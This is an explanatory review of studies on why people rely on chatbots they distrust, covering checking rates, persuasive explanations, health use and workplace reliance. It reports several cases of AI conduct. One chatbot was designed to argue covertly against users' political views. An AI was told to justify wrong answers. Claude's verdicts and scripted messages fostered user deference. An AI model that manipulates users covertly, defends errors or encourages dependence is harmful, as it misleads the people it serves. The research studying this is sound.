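In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how often users question a chatbot's answers during conversations. They used publicly shared conversations with four chatbots, along with ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to release. They found 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of these cases, and carried on without doing so in the rest.

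The true rate of checking could be higher or lower. The records do not include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who looked the answer up without saying so counts as accepting it. The data also leave out answers that got no reply, and people who share their conversations may not be typical. A language model classified the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its decisions that a user was checking or disputing an answer.

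Users concentrated their questioning in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, the most sceptical tenth had a questioning rate of about 71 per cent or more. This group included 14 per cent of conversations about technical help and 5 per cent of those about writing. One explanation is that running code is an easy and effective way to check it. Users also discover errors when code fails, even if they hadn't decided to check it, but they may never notice that a paragraph is weak.

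Many answers gave users little to check against. About 32 per cent appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority, although a small audit suggests that a third of these detections were false. Only 1.3 per cent contained a web address, though some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. When an answer has no link, the user must find a source from scratch, which raises c. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure takes almost no effort, but it may catch few errors because the system that produced the answer is also checking it.

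People rarely open a source even when it is one click away. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different searches, about 18 per cent of which produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 per cent for pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits, according to Pew's report, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*.

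People click on search results mainly to find an answer, and a summary may already have given them one, so the gap between 8 and 15 per cent does not measure a decline in checking. Searches that produce summaries may also differ from those that do not. The 1 per cent figure is closer to a measure of checking, since it counts clicks on links to the summary's sources. Even so, checking this rarely could be sensible if most of the searches were trivial. If opening and reading a source takes 1 minute and catches 80 per cent of errors, but a wrong answer would waste only 2 minutes, checking saves time on average only when the answer has less than about a 38 per cent chance of being right. Pew's data do not show whether people clicked more often when an error would have been serious.

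Surveys can ask about stakes, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. People who say they check may have glanced at one website or spent an hour in a library, so *Alignment Debt* (2025) asked both whether they verified AI output and how many sources they consulted. Al-Sibai (2025), in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI*, describes a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University in which 319 people who use AI at work gave more than 900 examples of doing so. Those who trusted the AI's accuracy reported less critical thinking, while those who trusted it less reported more when they reviewed its output. The drop was a particular concern in routine and low-stakes tasks. People who weigh the effort of checking against its benefits would behave this way. But the workers were describing their own thinking, so the survey could not capture deference they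 didn't notice.

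## How an answer persuades people who doubt its source

People who accept a chatbot's answer without checking it have usually still read it, and the answer often includes reasons. Suppose a woman who distrusts chatbots asks one whether she can claim her home office against tax. A "yes" alone would do little to persuade her. But the chatbot also states a rule, applies it to her working hours and calculates a figure, and this convinces her. She still distrusts chatbots, but that no longer seems relevant to her because she thinks she is agreeing with an argument.

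### Two routes to belief

A person can believe a claim because of who made it, which is authority attribution, or because the reasons given for it look good. Distrust removes the first basis for belief, since the source's word now counts for little, but anyone who reads on can still find the reasons convincing.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, summarise two models of when people take each route. People with little ability or motivation to think about a message go by easy cues, such as the source's credibility, while people with more of both also weigh the arguments. In one of the original papers, Chaiken (1980) emphasised the simple rules that people use instead of thinking in detail. Such rules can apply to content too. The woman with the tax question cannot tell whether the rule is real, so she may go by how detailed and orderly the explanation looks,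 which means an answer's content can persuade her even if it is wrong.

In a classic experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested how much less people are persuaded by a source they distrust. They gave history students at Yale four short topical articles, including one on whether an atomic submarine was feasible. Each article ended with the name of either a trusted or a distrusted source, but the text was otherwise the same. The submarine article was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent of students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1 per cent considered trustworthy.

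Students moved towards an article's view in a net 23 per cent of cases when they trusted its source and 7 per cent when they distrusted it, after subtracting cases where they moved the other way. They learned about as much from both, correctly answering 84 and 82 per cent of factual questions about the articles, a difference that chance could explain. The main analysis covers only 61 students, but later work also found a sizeable source effect. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis that put the immediate advantage of a credible source at 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations.

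### What happens when readers learn that an AI wrote the text

If readers distrusted AI as much as Yale students distrusted Pravda, telling them that an AI wrote a text would remove most of its influence. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024 in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Everyone read an argument by OpenAI's GPT-4o for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing.

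The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. It rose by about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the confidence intervals, the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the gain by more than about 3 points. Older participants, however, responded about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

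This is good evidence that an AI label has little effect on the average reader, but weaker evidence about readers who distrust AI, because the researchers did not measure general attitudes to it. The label also included the word "expert", which gave the AI some credibility. The researchers also told GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsement, so a reader could dismiss the AI and still believe the experts it mentioned.

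Other experiments found that labels do reduce belief. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but not when they did. In another experiment from the survey, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the author as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

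Labels could also make readers worse at telling true from false. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct science texts less credible. The Debrief reports from the same experiment that readers often found misinformation more credible with the label than without it.

Distrust may even weaken the content route, if people read a text less carefully once they know an AI wrote it. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that a public health message was less credible when it opened by saying an AI wrote it, and that people retained 17 per cent less information. The students at Yale learned as much from sources they distrusted, but they had instructions to read carefully and expected a quiz, whereas someone scrolling past a labelled post can stop reading. But in preliminary results from 997 people, *Perceptions of AI-generated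 news* (2025) found that an AI byline at the top of a news story had no significant effect on credibility. Credibility fell when readers learned afterwards that the publisher had concealed its use of AI.

### Length, certainty and explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied which features of an answer make people believe it. Participants saw questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users usually don't see.

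In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that the explanations did not convey. On multiple-choice questions, participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

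In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, the short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. People became more confident in the answer as the explanations got longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models tested are old (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o), and newer ones make fewer errors. But the effect of length concerns how people read, and there is no obvious reason a better model would change that.

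Expressed certainty also had a strong effect. Participants were more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". Relying on this wording is sensible if it matches the adviser's real confidence. When the researchers counted only the cases where it matched the model's confidence, participants were better at spotting wrong answers. But their own answers did not improve, because most of them knew too little to find a better one. Participants gave the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, and the model would have been right in 39 per cent.

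An explanation can also undermine a check that is already under way. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge whether facts that an AI had extracted from science articles were correct. The researchers had made about 30 per cent of the facts wrong. One group could open the full article, one saw the three most relevant passages, and one saw a second AI's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. The groups accepted 71.5, 64.7 and 86.5 per cent of the answers, and judged 85.7, 83.1 and 80.8 per cent of them correctly. If exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong for everyone, these averages are enough to work out how each group treated right and wrong answers:

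| What people could consult | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages from the article | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% |

People given the explanation missed more than twice as many errors as people given the article, although they were just as confident in their judgements and worked faster. The second AI had been told to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so an explanation from a more neutral checker might have done less harm.

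The explanations also raised trust in the AI that had extracted the facts. People who saw them rated their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those given the full article and 4.3 for those given passages. So trust can result from persuasive content as well as lead to acceptance, and someone who starts out sceptical may not stay that way. The correlation of 0.57 between trust and acceptance in this experiment therefore partly reflects the explanations' effect on both.

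### Citations and shared values

A citation can persuade people who distrust a chatbot because it gives the answer the authority of another source. A man who would not take a chatbot's word about a drug may accept the same sentence with a link to a medical journal. If he opens the link, he can compare the answer with the source, much as the people with passages did when they caught most of the errors. Otherwise, the link can only reassure him, as is the case for most citations in Google's AI summaries, since users hardly ever click on them.

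To measure how much an unopened citation persuades, researchers would have to compare identical answers with and without one. *Argumentation Explicitness and Persuasive Effect* (1998) reviewed studies of ordinary persuasive messages that made this comparison. A study of chatbots could usefully add a third condition, in which the links lead to irrelevant pages. If people who never clicked accepted those answers as readily as answers with genuine links, they would be persuaded by the mere presence of a citation.

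People also like an adviser whose reasons reflect their own values, even when it recommends something those values seem to oppose. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For example, a parent who cares most about family has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. One adviser recommended family time because being present matters, one recommended family time because it would leave the parent free for a bigger job later, and one recommended the promotion because the money would help care for the children.

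Participants most often chose to consult the third kind of adviser, which appealed to their values but recommended the opposite course. It received 40 per cent of choices, about 8 points more than the adviser that matched them on both counts. These choices measure whom people want to hear from, and participants may have wanted a second opinion without intending to follow it. The preference weakened when the researchers asked about new tasks. In those tasks, when the AI would act on the person's behalf, 38 per cent of choices were for no adviser.

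### Warmth and personal tailoring

Developers can also change an assistant's manner without changing its arguments. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide on a budget for a fictional city threatened by floods. Participants first read an assessment in which experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. They then talked to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again.

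The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. It was warm with half of the participants, using greetings, praise and emojis, and neutral with the rest. Independently of this, half received explanations that drew on their job, studies or hobbies. In each of the four conditions, 38 to 44 per cent of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. Among those who had first sided with the experts, 54 to 60 per cent switched.

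Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on these decisions. Unexpectedly, warmth alone and tailoring alone each reduced people's loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, while the two together did no better than the plain assistant. An assistant evidently does not need warmth or personal data to move people away from expert advice.

The researchers distinguished trust in the assistant's competence from emotional trust, or feeling comfortable relying on it. Of the two, only trust in competence predicted whether people would switch, though other factors also predicted it. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more, a small example of low trust alongside high reliance. As in the fact-checking and health-advice studies, the researchers asked about trust only after the decision, which may have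 inflated the link between trust and switching.

Yazan and colleagues describe the switching as deference, but some people may have weighed the arguments and found them good. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, so some of the switching could come from being asked twice. But only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected the budget switched the other way, which suggests that the assistant caused most of the switching. Because the city was invented and the question had no right answer, participants had nothing to lose and no knowledge of their own to set against the arguments.

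### When people forget why they doubted

A man reads a chatbot's claim that a vitamin prevents colds and dismisses it because chatbots make things up. A month later he tells a friend he has read somewhere that the vitamin works. Psychologists call this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect. The name comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Their opinions had moved further towards an army film's message nine weeks after they saw it than five days after.

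Hovland and Weiss tested the idea by questioning their students again after four weeks. The articles from trusted sources had lost influence, while those from distrusted sources had kept theirs or gained a little. The students could still name the sources when asked. Hovland and Weiss concluded that a claim can persuade people who still remember its distrusted source, as long as they don't think of the source when the claim comes to mind.

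Later research found that the effect is real but usually small. Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets, with an average delay of about two and a half weeks. Agreement with messages from doubtful sources rose by 0.08 standard deviations, but it rose just as much among people who had seen no message. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, so on average the gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed mainly because the trusted ones lost influence.

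Agreement actually rose over time, by 0.25 standard deviations, when people were able and motivated to think about the message and learned only after receiving it that its source was doubtful. The rise was larger when doubt about the source had at first cancelled the message's effect, because there was more persuasion to recover.

No published study appears to have tested the sleeper effect with messages that carry an AI label. The closest evidence concerns warnings on fake news. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that these warnings help only briefly, and offers the sleeper effect as one explanation. Under the conditions identified in the meta-analysis, a later rise in persuasion is less likely with chatbots, because someone who opens ChatGPT knows the source before reading. If an AI label reduces a message's influence as little as Gallegos and colleagues found, there is also little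 influence to regain over time. The effect is more plausible when people read an article closely and discover at the end, or the next day, that an AI wrote it.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Most of these experiments paid people to read a persuasive message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion within users' own chatbot conversations. They built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their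 view. The rest used only the ordinary chatbot.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, that is a shift of 1 percentage point compared with 21.

This is strong evidence against the fear that a chatbot can easily change its users' politics without their noticing. Even with extra features that steered people towards economic topics, 40 per cent of the covert group never saw the message. The views of those who did see it shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations. A typical covert conversation included only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. The experiment with chatbot advisers and static hints supports the same conclusion, since an adviser that argued its case changed far more answers than one that merely stated it.

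People in the open conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them, and 1.28 standard deviations more biased, than people who had chatted about autumn did. The chatbot still shifted their views. Evidently, suspecting a source's motives does not stop its arguments from working, at least on a policy that few people have firm views about.

The comparison favours the open conversation somewhat, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. In a separate test on the same platform, a conversation praising social media kept about 60 per cent of its effect after three weeks. If the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, its effect would still be about six times that of the covert arguments.

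Trust in the platform made no clear difference to how far the covert arguments moved people. Those who had trusted it beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those who had not by 0.021, a gap that chance could easily produce with effects this small. The bigger obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. That obstacle disappears when someone asks a chatbot directly about a tax rule or a medicine.

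## Convenience, privacy and the lack of alternatives

Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule or a medicine could often have asked an accountant or a pharmacist instead. But a chatbot answers in seconds, at any hour, often for free, and without another person hearing the question. People may therefore ask the chatbot first even if they think the expert is more likely to be right.

### Choosing between two sources

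Let p again be the user's estimate of the chance that an answer is right, and L the loss from a wrong one. V is what a right answer is worth, and c is now the cost of asking. The expected value of asking a source is

p × V − (1 − p) × L − c

Suppose a right answer would save a woman 60 minutes of work and a wrong one would do no harm. She believes an AI system is 70 per cent accurate, and asking it takes 2 minutes. She believes an expert is 95 per cent accurate, but getting an answer takes 30 minutes. By her estimates, asking the AI saves her an average of 40 minutes (0.7 × 60 − 2) and asking the expert saves 27 (0.95 × 60 − 30), so she does better with the AI even though she trusts it less.

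Her choice can change if any of these numbers changes:

| Situation | Value of asking the AI | Value of asking the expert |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer does no harm | 40 minutes | 27 minutes |
| A wrong answer costs 60 minutes | 22 minutes | 24 minutes |
| No harm, but she thinks the AI is only 50 per cent accurate | 28 minutes | 27 minutes |
| No harm, and the expert takes only 15 minutes | 40 minutes | 42 minutes |

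When errors do no harm, she still chooses the AI even if her estimate of its accuracy falls from 70 to 50 per cent. She switches to the expert if reaching the expert takes half as long, or if a wrong answer would lose her more than 52 minutes.

She needs less accuracy from the AI when she cannot ask the expert. If a wrong answer would waste 60 minutes of her time and she can ask the expert, she should choose the AI only if she thinks it is more than about 72 per cent accurate. If her only other option is to do without an answer, 52 per cent is enough.

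People can also consult both an AI and an expert. Asking the AI first adds only 2 minutes to the 30 that the expert takes, so someone who starts with a chatbot may not have given up on experts.

### Eight students and their teachers

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of electrical engineering explanations, one from a human and one from an AI, and some of the explanations were wrong. They saw the pairs first without labels, and later with labels that were either correct or swapped. They also talked about where they went for help.

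The students trusted their teachers more than AI. They thought instructors and teaching assistants knew the subject and where learners struggle, while AI made things up, reasoned shallowly and was weak at maths. Yet they said they asked AI more often, because they were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a teacher. One student valued the teaching assistants' knowledge but did not "want to bother them". Another called AI "terrible at math", but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." A third could check things with AI "privately without anyone judging me", and used it "way more than I probably should".

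Embarrassment makes the better source harder to ask, as the expert's 30 minutes do in the example. At two in the morning, the teacher isn't available at all.

Eight interviews can show that some people combine low trust with high reliance, and what reasons they give, but not how common this is. Even if all eight students had described the same pattern and had been a random sample, their answers would be weak evidence about students in general. If only 69 per cent of students fit the pattern, all eight people in a random sample would still describe it about one time in 20. These eight were volunteers whom the researchers found through class forums and referrals. The researchers also did not observe them seeking help, so their high reliance on AI is self-reported.

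Pal and colleagues call the pattern a "systematic dissociation" and suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently. The interviews don't support a claim that strong. A student can weigh both accuracy and embarrassment, and one who thinks AI is terrible at maths may well ask it fewer maths questions. A better test would let one class send its teachers questions anonymously and check whether it used AI less than a class that couldn't. Pal and colleagues recommend such channels, which might work better than persuading students to think less of AI because they could reduce embarrassment.

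### Who asks AI about their health, and why

Health questions are a harder case because a wrong answer can do serious damage and the better source may be expensive or slow to reach. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. In the past year, 32 per cent had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health, compared with 80 per cent who had asked a health professional and 68 per cent who had used a search engine. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29 per cent of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 per cent in 2024.

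Young people ask AI health questions more often than older people, especially about mental health. Among adults under 30, 28 per cent had used AI for mental health, compared with 8 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Uninsured people were about twice as likely as insured people to ask about mental health (30 per cent, compared with 14), but there was no clear difference between the two groups for physical health.

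Few people go to AI first for health information, however. YouGov found that 8 per cent of Generation Z and 11 per cent of millennials do. But only 11 per cent of Generation Z go to a health professional first, compared with 32 per cent of baby boomers and older people.

In the March poll, KFF asked people who had used AI for health information about their reasons for doing so:

| Major reason for using AI | Share of users |
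|---|---|
| Wanted quick or immediate information or support | 65% |
| Wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider | 41% |
| Felt more comfortable looking it up privately | 36% |
| Received test results before they could discuss them with a provider | 28% |
| Could not afford to see a provider | 19% |
| Had no regular provider or could not get an appointment | 18% |
| Thought the information was as reliable as a provider's | 18% |

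Speed was a major reason for more than three times as many users as reliability was, though 65 per cent of users called reliability at least a minor reason. We would expect this from the comparison between sources if people need an answer to be good enough and then choose mainly by how easy it is to get.

Some users had no good alternative. The lack of a provider or an appointment was a major reason for 38 per cent of users under 30 and 6 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults from late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 32 per cent of those with household incomes below $24,000 had done so because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2 per cent of those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

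HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), which covers the same survey, reports that 14 per cent of recent users could not pay for a visit and 27 per cent did not want to pay for one. Another 21 per cent turned to AI because a provider had once made them feel dismissed or ignored. For them, low trust in providers may have mattered as much as any trust in AI.

People without a doctor also turn to social media. In KFF's later poll, 17 per cent of those who used social media for health information said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not afford one. That is close to the figures for AI, so people may use AI for health information partly because it is available.

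### Private from whom?

Chatbots attract people by offering privacy from other people, though most of these people know that a company may see what they type. In KFF's March poll, 77 per cent of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Yet 41 per cent of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes. Of those who had done so, 65 per cent were concerned about its privacy.

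People who worry about privacy but upload their information anyway may be acting consistently. A man with an embarrassing rash may mind his doctor's reaction much more than a company's records. But the wish for privacy from a doctor cannot explain most use of AI for health. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a press release on the Gallup survey, most recent users still prefer a provider for sensitive conversations.

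### Do they then see a doctor?

KFF found that 58 per cent of people who asked AI about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while 42 per cent of those who asked about mental health followed up with a professional. In the Gallup survey, 59 per cent of recent users had used AI for research before seeing a doctor and 56 per cent had used it afterwards. PBS describes Rakesia Wilson, a woman in Alabama who used AI to understand her lab results after seeing a hormone specialist.

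People who do not follow up have not necessarily replaced a doctor with a chatbot. In the Gallup survey, 59 per cent of recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise, and few such questions need a doctor. Fourteen per cent of recent users said that AI's advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days, which is a more direct measure of replacement. Neither poll can show how many of these people needed to see a doctor, so some may have missed something serious while others may have avoided an unnecessary trip.

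In the Gallup survey, 33 per cent of these users trusted AI's health information, 34 per cent distrusted it and the rest did neither. Only 4 per cent strongly trusted it, while 14 per cent had skipped a visit, so at least 10 per cent skipped one without strong trust. This supports Raynes and Maese's view that many Americans make health decisions on AI's advice without full confidence in it. But everyone who skipped a visit could belong to the 33 per cent who trust AI's information, so the survey doesn't show that people who distrust it skip visits on its advice.

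KFF's figures look much more favourable to AI than Gallup's. In KFF's March poll, 69 per cent of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18 per cent of those who had not. The two polls probably differ because Gallup offered a neutral answer. Adding Gallup's neutral group to its trusting group gives 66 per cent, close to KFF's 69 per cent.

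A lack of alternatives may affect trust in AI. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. People may think better of a source when they have no other, or those who trust AI may try less hard to find a doctor.

Users may also think they can pick out the good answers. In KFF's later poll, 69 per cent of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true from false health information from chatbots, compared with 51 per cent of those who used it less often or never. It makes sense for people who can do this to consult a source that is often wrong. KFF did not test whether its respondents could, but the experiments on explanations found that people were only slightly better than chance at telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones.

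### Users who put a chatbot above themselves

Some users place a chatbot's judgement above their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations.

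"Authority projection" is a term for treating an AI as an authority figure whose guidance is superior or definitive. In a mild case, a user tells Claude that it is the expert on some subject. In a moderate case, the user regularly puts Claude's judgement above their own, with remarks such as "you know better than me". In a severe case, the user explicitly submits to it. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions.

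Authority projection is an extreme form of authority attribution, and its severe form is rare. The severe form occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations, but much less often than signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, which appeared in about one in 300. The classification was also imperfect. When the researchers sorted 539 conversations by the role users gave Claude, the most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. In the next most common group, users made Claude call *them* "Master", which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

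Sharma and colleagues reported how often "disempowerment potential" occurred in each subject, but did not break down the narrower category of authority projection in this way. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could lead someone to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and about 5 per cent of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. Authority projection tended to occur together with disempowerment potential, so it may cluster in the same subjects.

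Someone who asks an AI whether to leave a partner cannot test the answer the way a programmer can test code by running it, and may not want to ask a friend. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest and appeared to send its wording unchanged.

The study also found that in about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence on Claude, users' other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the remaining users had some support, and Claude filled the gaps. A smaller group had strong support and still depended heavily on Claude, so people can become dependent without being isolated.

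### Why users liked these conversations

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues do not establish why. One plausible reason is that Claude gave users what they asked for, which was usually a verdict on someone's character, a script to follow or confirmation of a belief. The researchers also suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer.

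Ratings were below average when the conversation showed that a user had acted against their own values, and these users often seemed to regret it. Some sent a message that Claude had written, then complained that it "wasn't me". But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false, probably because they hadn't noticed. A thumbs-up therefore reflects how a conversation felt at the time more than whether the advice was good.

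Sharma and colleagues did not measure trust. A user who writes "you know better than me" sounds trusting, but the researchers didn't ask what that user thinks of AI's accuracy. Someone who sends Claude's message to an ex-partner because no friend is awake would look the same in the data as someone who thinks Claude is never wrong. The study is good evidence that a small share of users defer to a chatbot on personal matters, but not of how many of those users distrust it.

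### AI answers that people did not ask for

People can also get an AI's answer without choosing to use AI, most often in a search engine. In KFF's March poll, 39 per cent of adults said they actively use AI tools at least several times a week, but about 80 per cent come across AI-generated content that often without looking for it. KFF notes that many of the 68 per cent who searched for health information may have read an AI summary. In the Gallup survey, 55 per cent of recent health users had used AI tools within web searches, nearly as many as had used chatbots (61 per cent). The 55 per cent would not include people who read a summary without realising that an AI wrote it.

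Someone already looking at a search results page can read the AI summary with almost no effort, while every other source requires at least a click. A woman who would never open a chatbot may read the summary, find that it answers her question and stop there. She could then truthfully tell a pollster that she has never chosen to use AI.

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In its *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64 per cent of respondents said they visit the site less for simple questions, while 16 per cent said they visit more to check the sources of AI answers. Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in the subject, since AI summaries built partly on its users' answers take away its visitors. If fewer people visit, fewer may write new answers, and the site could become a worse alternative to AI.

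### AI at work

Employers can narrow the choice further by expecting staff to use AI. Stack Overflow writes that "everybody is being asked to get onboard or get left behind", but this is a comment, not a survey result. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) cites a Pew finding that 38 per cent of chatbot users have used one for work tasks. That figure does not separate people who chose to from people who had to.

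People who could miss out on a promotion for refusing to use AI may use it even when they think they would do better without it, so their use is not evidence that they trust it. Pal and colleagues cite earlier research in which reliance in legal and organisational settings varied more with pressure to be accountable than with measured trust.

Programmers are the best-documented case of people who use AI at work but doubt it. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 62 in 2024 and 79 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted AI's accuracy fell from 43 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and the share who distrusted it rose from 31 to 46 per cent, according to ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*.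 Our World in Data cautions that anyone can take Stack Overflow's survey, so respondents are not a random sample of programmers.

Trust seems to have rebounded spectacularly since. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of respondents have some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. But the two figures appear to come from different sets of answers. The new answers describe conditions under which people trust AI, and the 87 per cent includes everyone who chose any of them:

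| How much programmers trust AI's output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not for most tasks | 12% |

Someone who trusts AI only when they can easily verify its output might well have said a year earlier that they distrusted its accuracy. The largest group of programmers may therefore rely on AI without trusting it much, because they can check its output.

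This reliance can be heavy. Among respondents who use AI coding assistants or agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), 73 per cent use them daily, and about a third of people who use any AI tool every day do so for at least four hours. Respondents also choose tasks with some care. When they develop software with AI, 67 per cent use it to write code in areas they know, where they are most likely to notice mistakes. Only 20 per cent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on.

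Programmers also have good alternatives. In the 2026 survey, 72 per cent named the people they work with as a source of specific answers. A year earlier, Stack Overflow asked programmers why they might still turn to a person if AI could do most coding tasks, and 75 per cent said they would when they did not trust its answer. Unlike the student stuck at two in the morning, a programmer in an office can act on that distrust by asking a colleague.

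## Earlier reliance on distrusted experts, numbers and media

Long before chatbots existed, people relied on sources they doubted. They followed news they thought was biased, took medicines they could not assess and gave personal data to companies they suspected of misusing it. Three accounts from the 1990s explain this reliance differently, and each implies something different about what people do when their trust falls.

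### Expert systems that people cannot leave

Giddens (1990) argues in *The Consequences of Modernity* that modern life requires people to rely on expert systems, bodies of technical knowledge that laypeople cannot judge for themselves. People in earlier societies could ignore priests and sorcerers in daily life, but nobody can now completely avoid relying on the knowledge behind money, medicine or the water supply.

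Giddens does not think people are naive to defer to experts. They need trust only where they are ignorant, but ignorance also gives them a reason to doubt. They therefore mix deference with scepticism in what he calls a "bargain with modernity". Someone who objects to fluoride may buy bottled water or even move, but hardly anyone gives up piped water altogether. He describes everyday trust as mostly a "tacit acceptance of circumstances in which other alternatives are largely foreclosed", though he denies that it is just passive dependence.

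People's trust in a system also depends on their experiences at "access points", where they meet someone who represents it. On a plane, the calm of the cabin crew probably reassures passengers as much as safety statistics do. A bad experience can drive people away if leaving is easy. A woman whose heating engineers keep failing to fix her boiler may learn to do it herself. An investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice may switch to a savings account, but would find it very hard to stop using money. People who cannot leave may become cynical.

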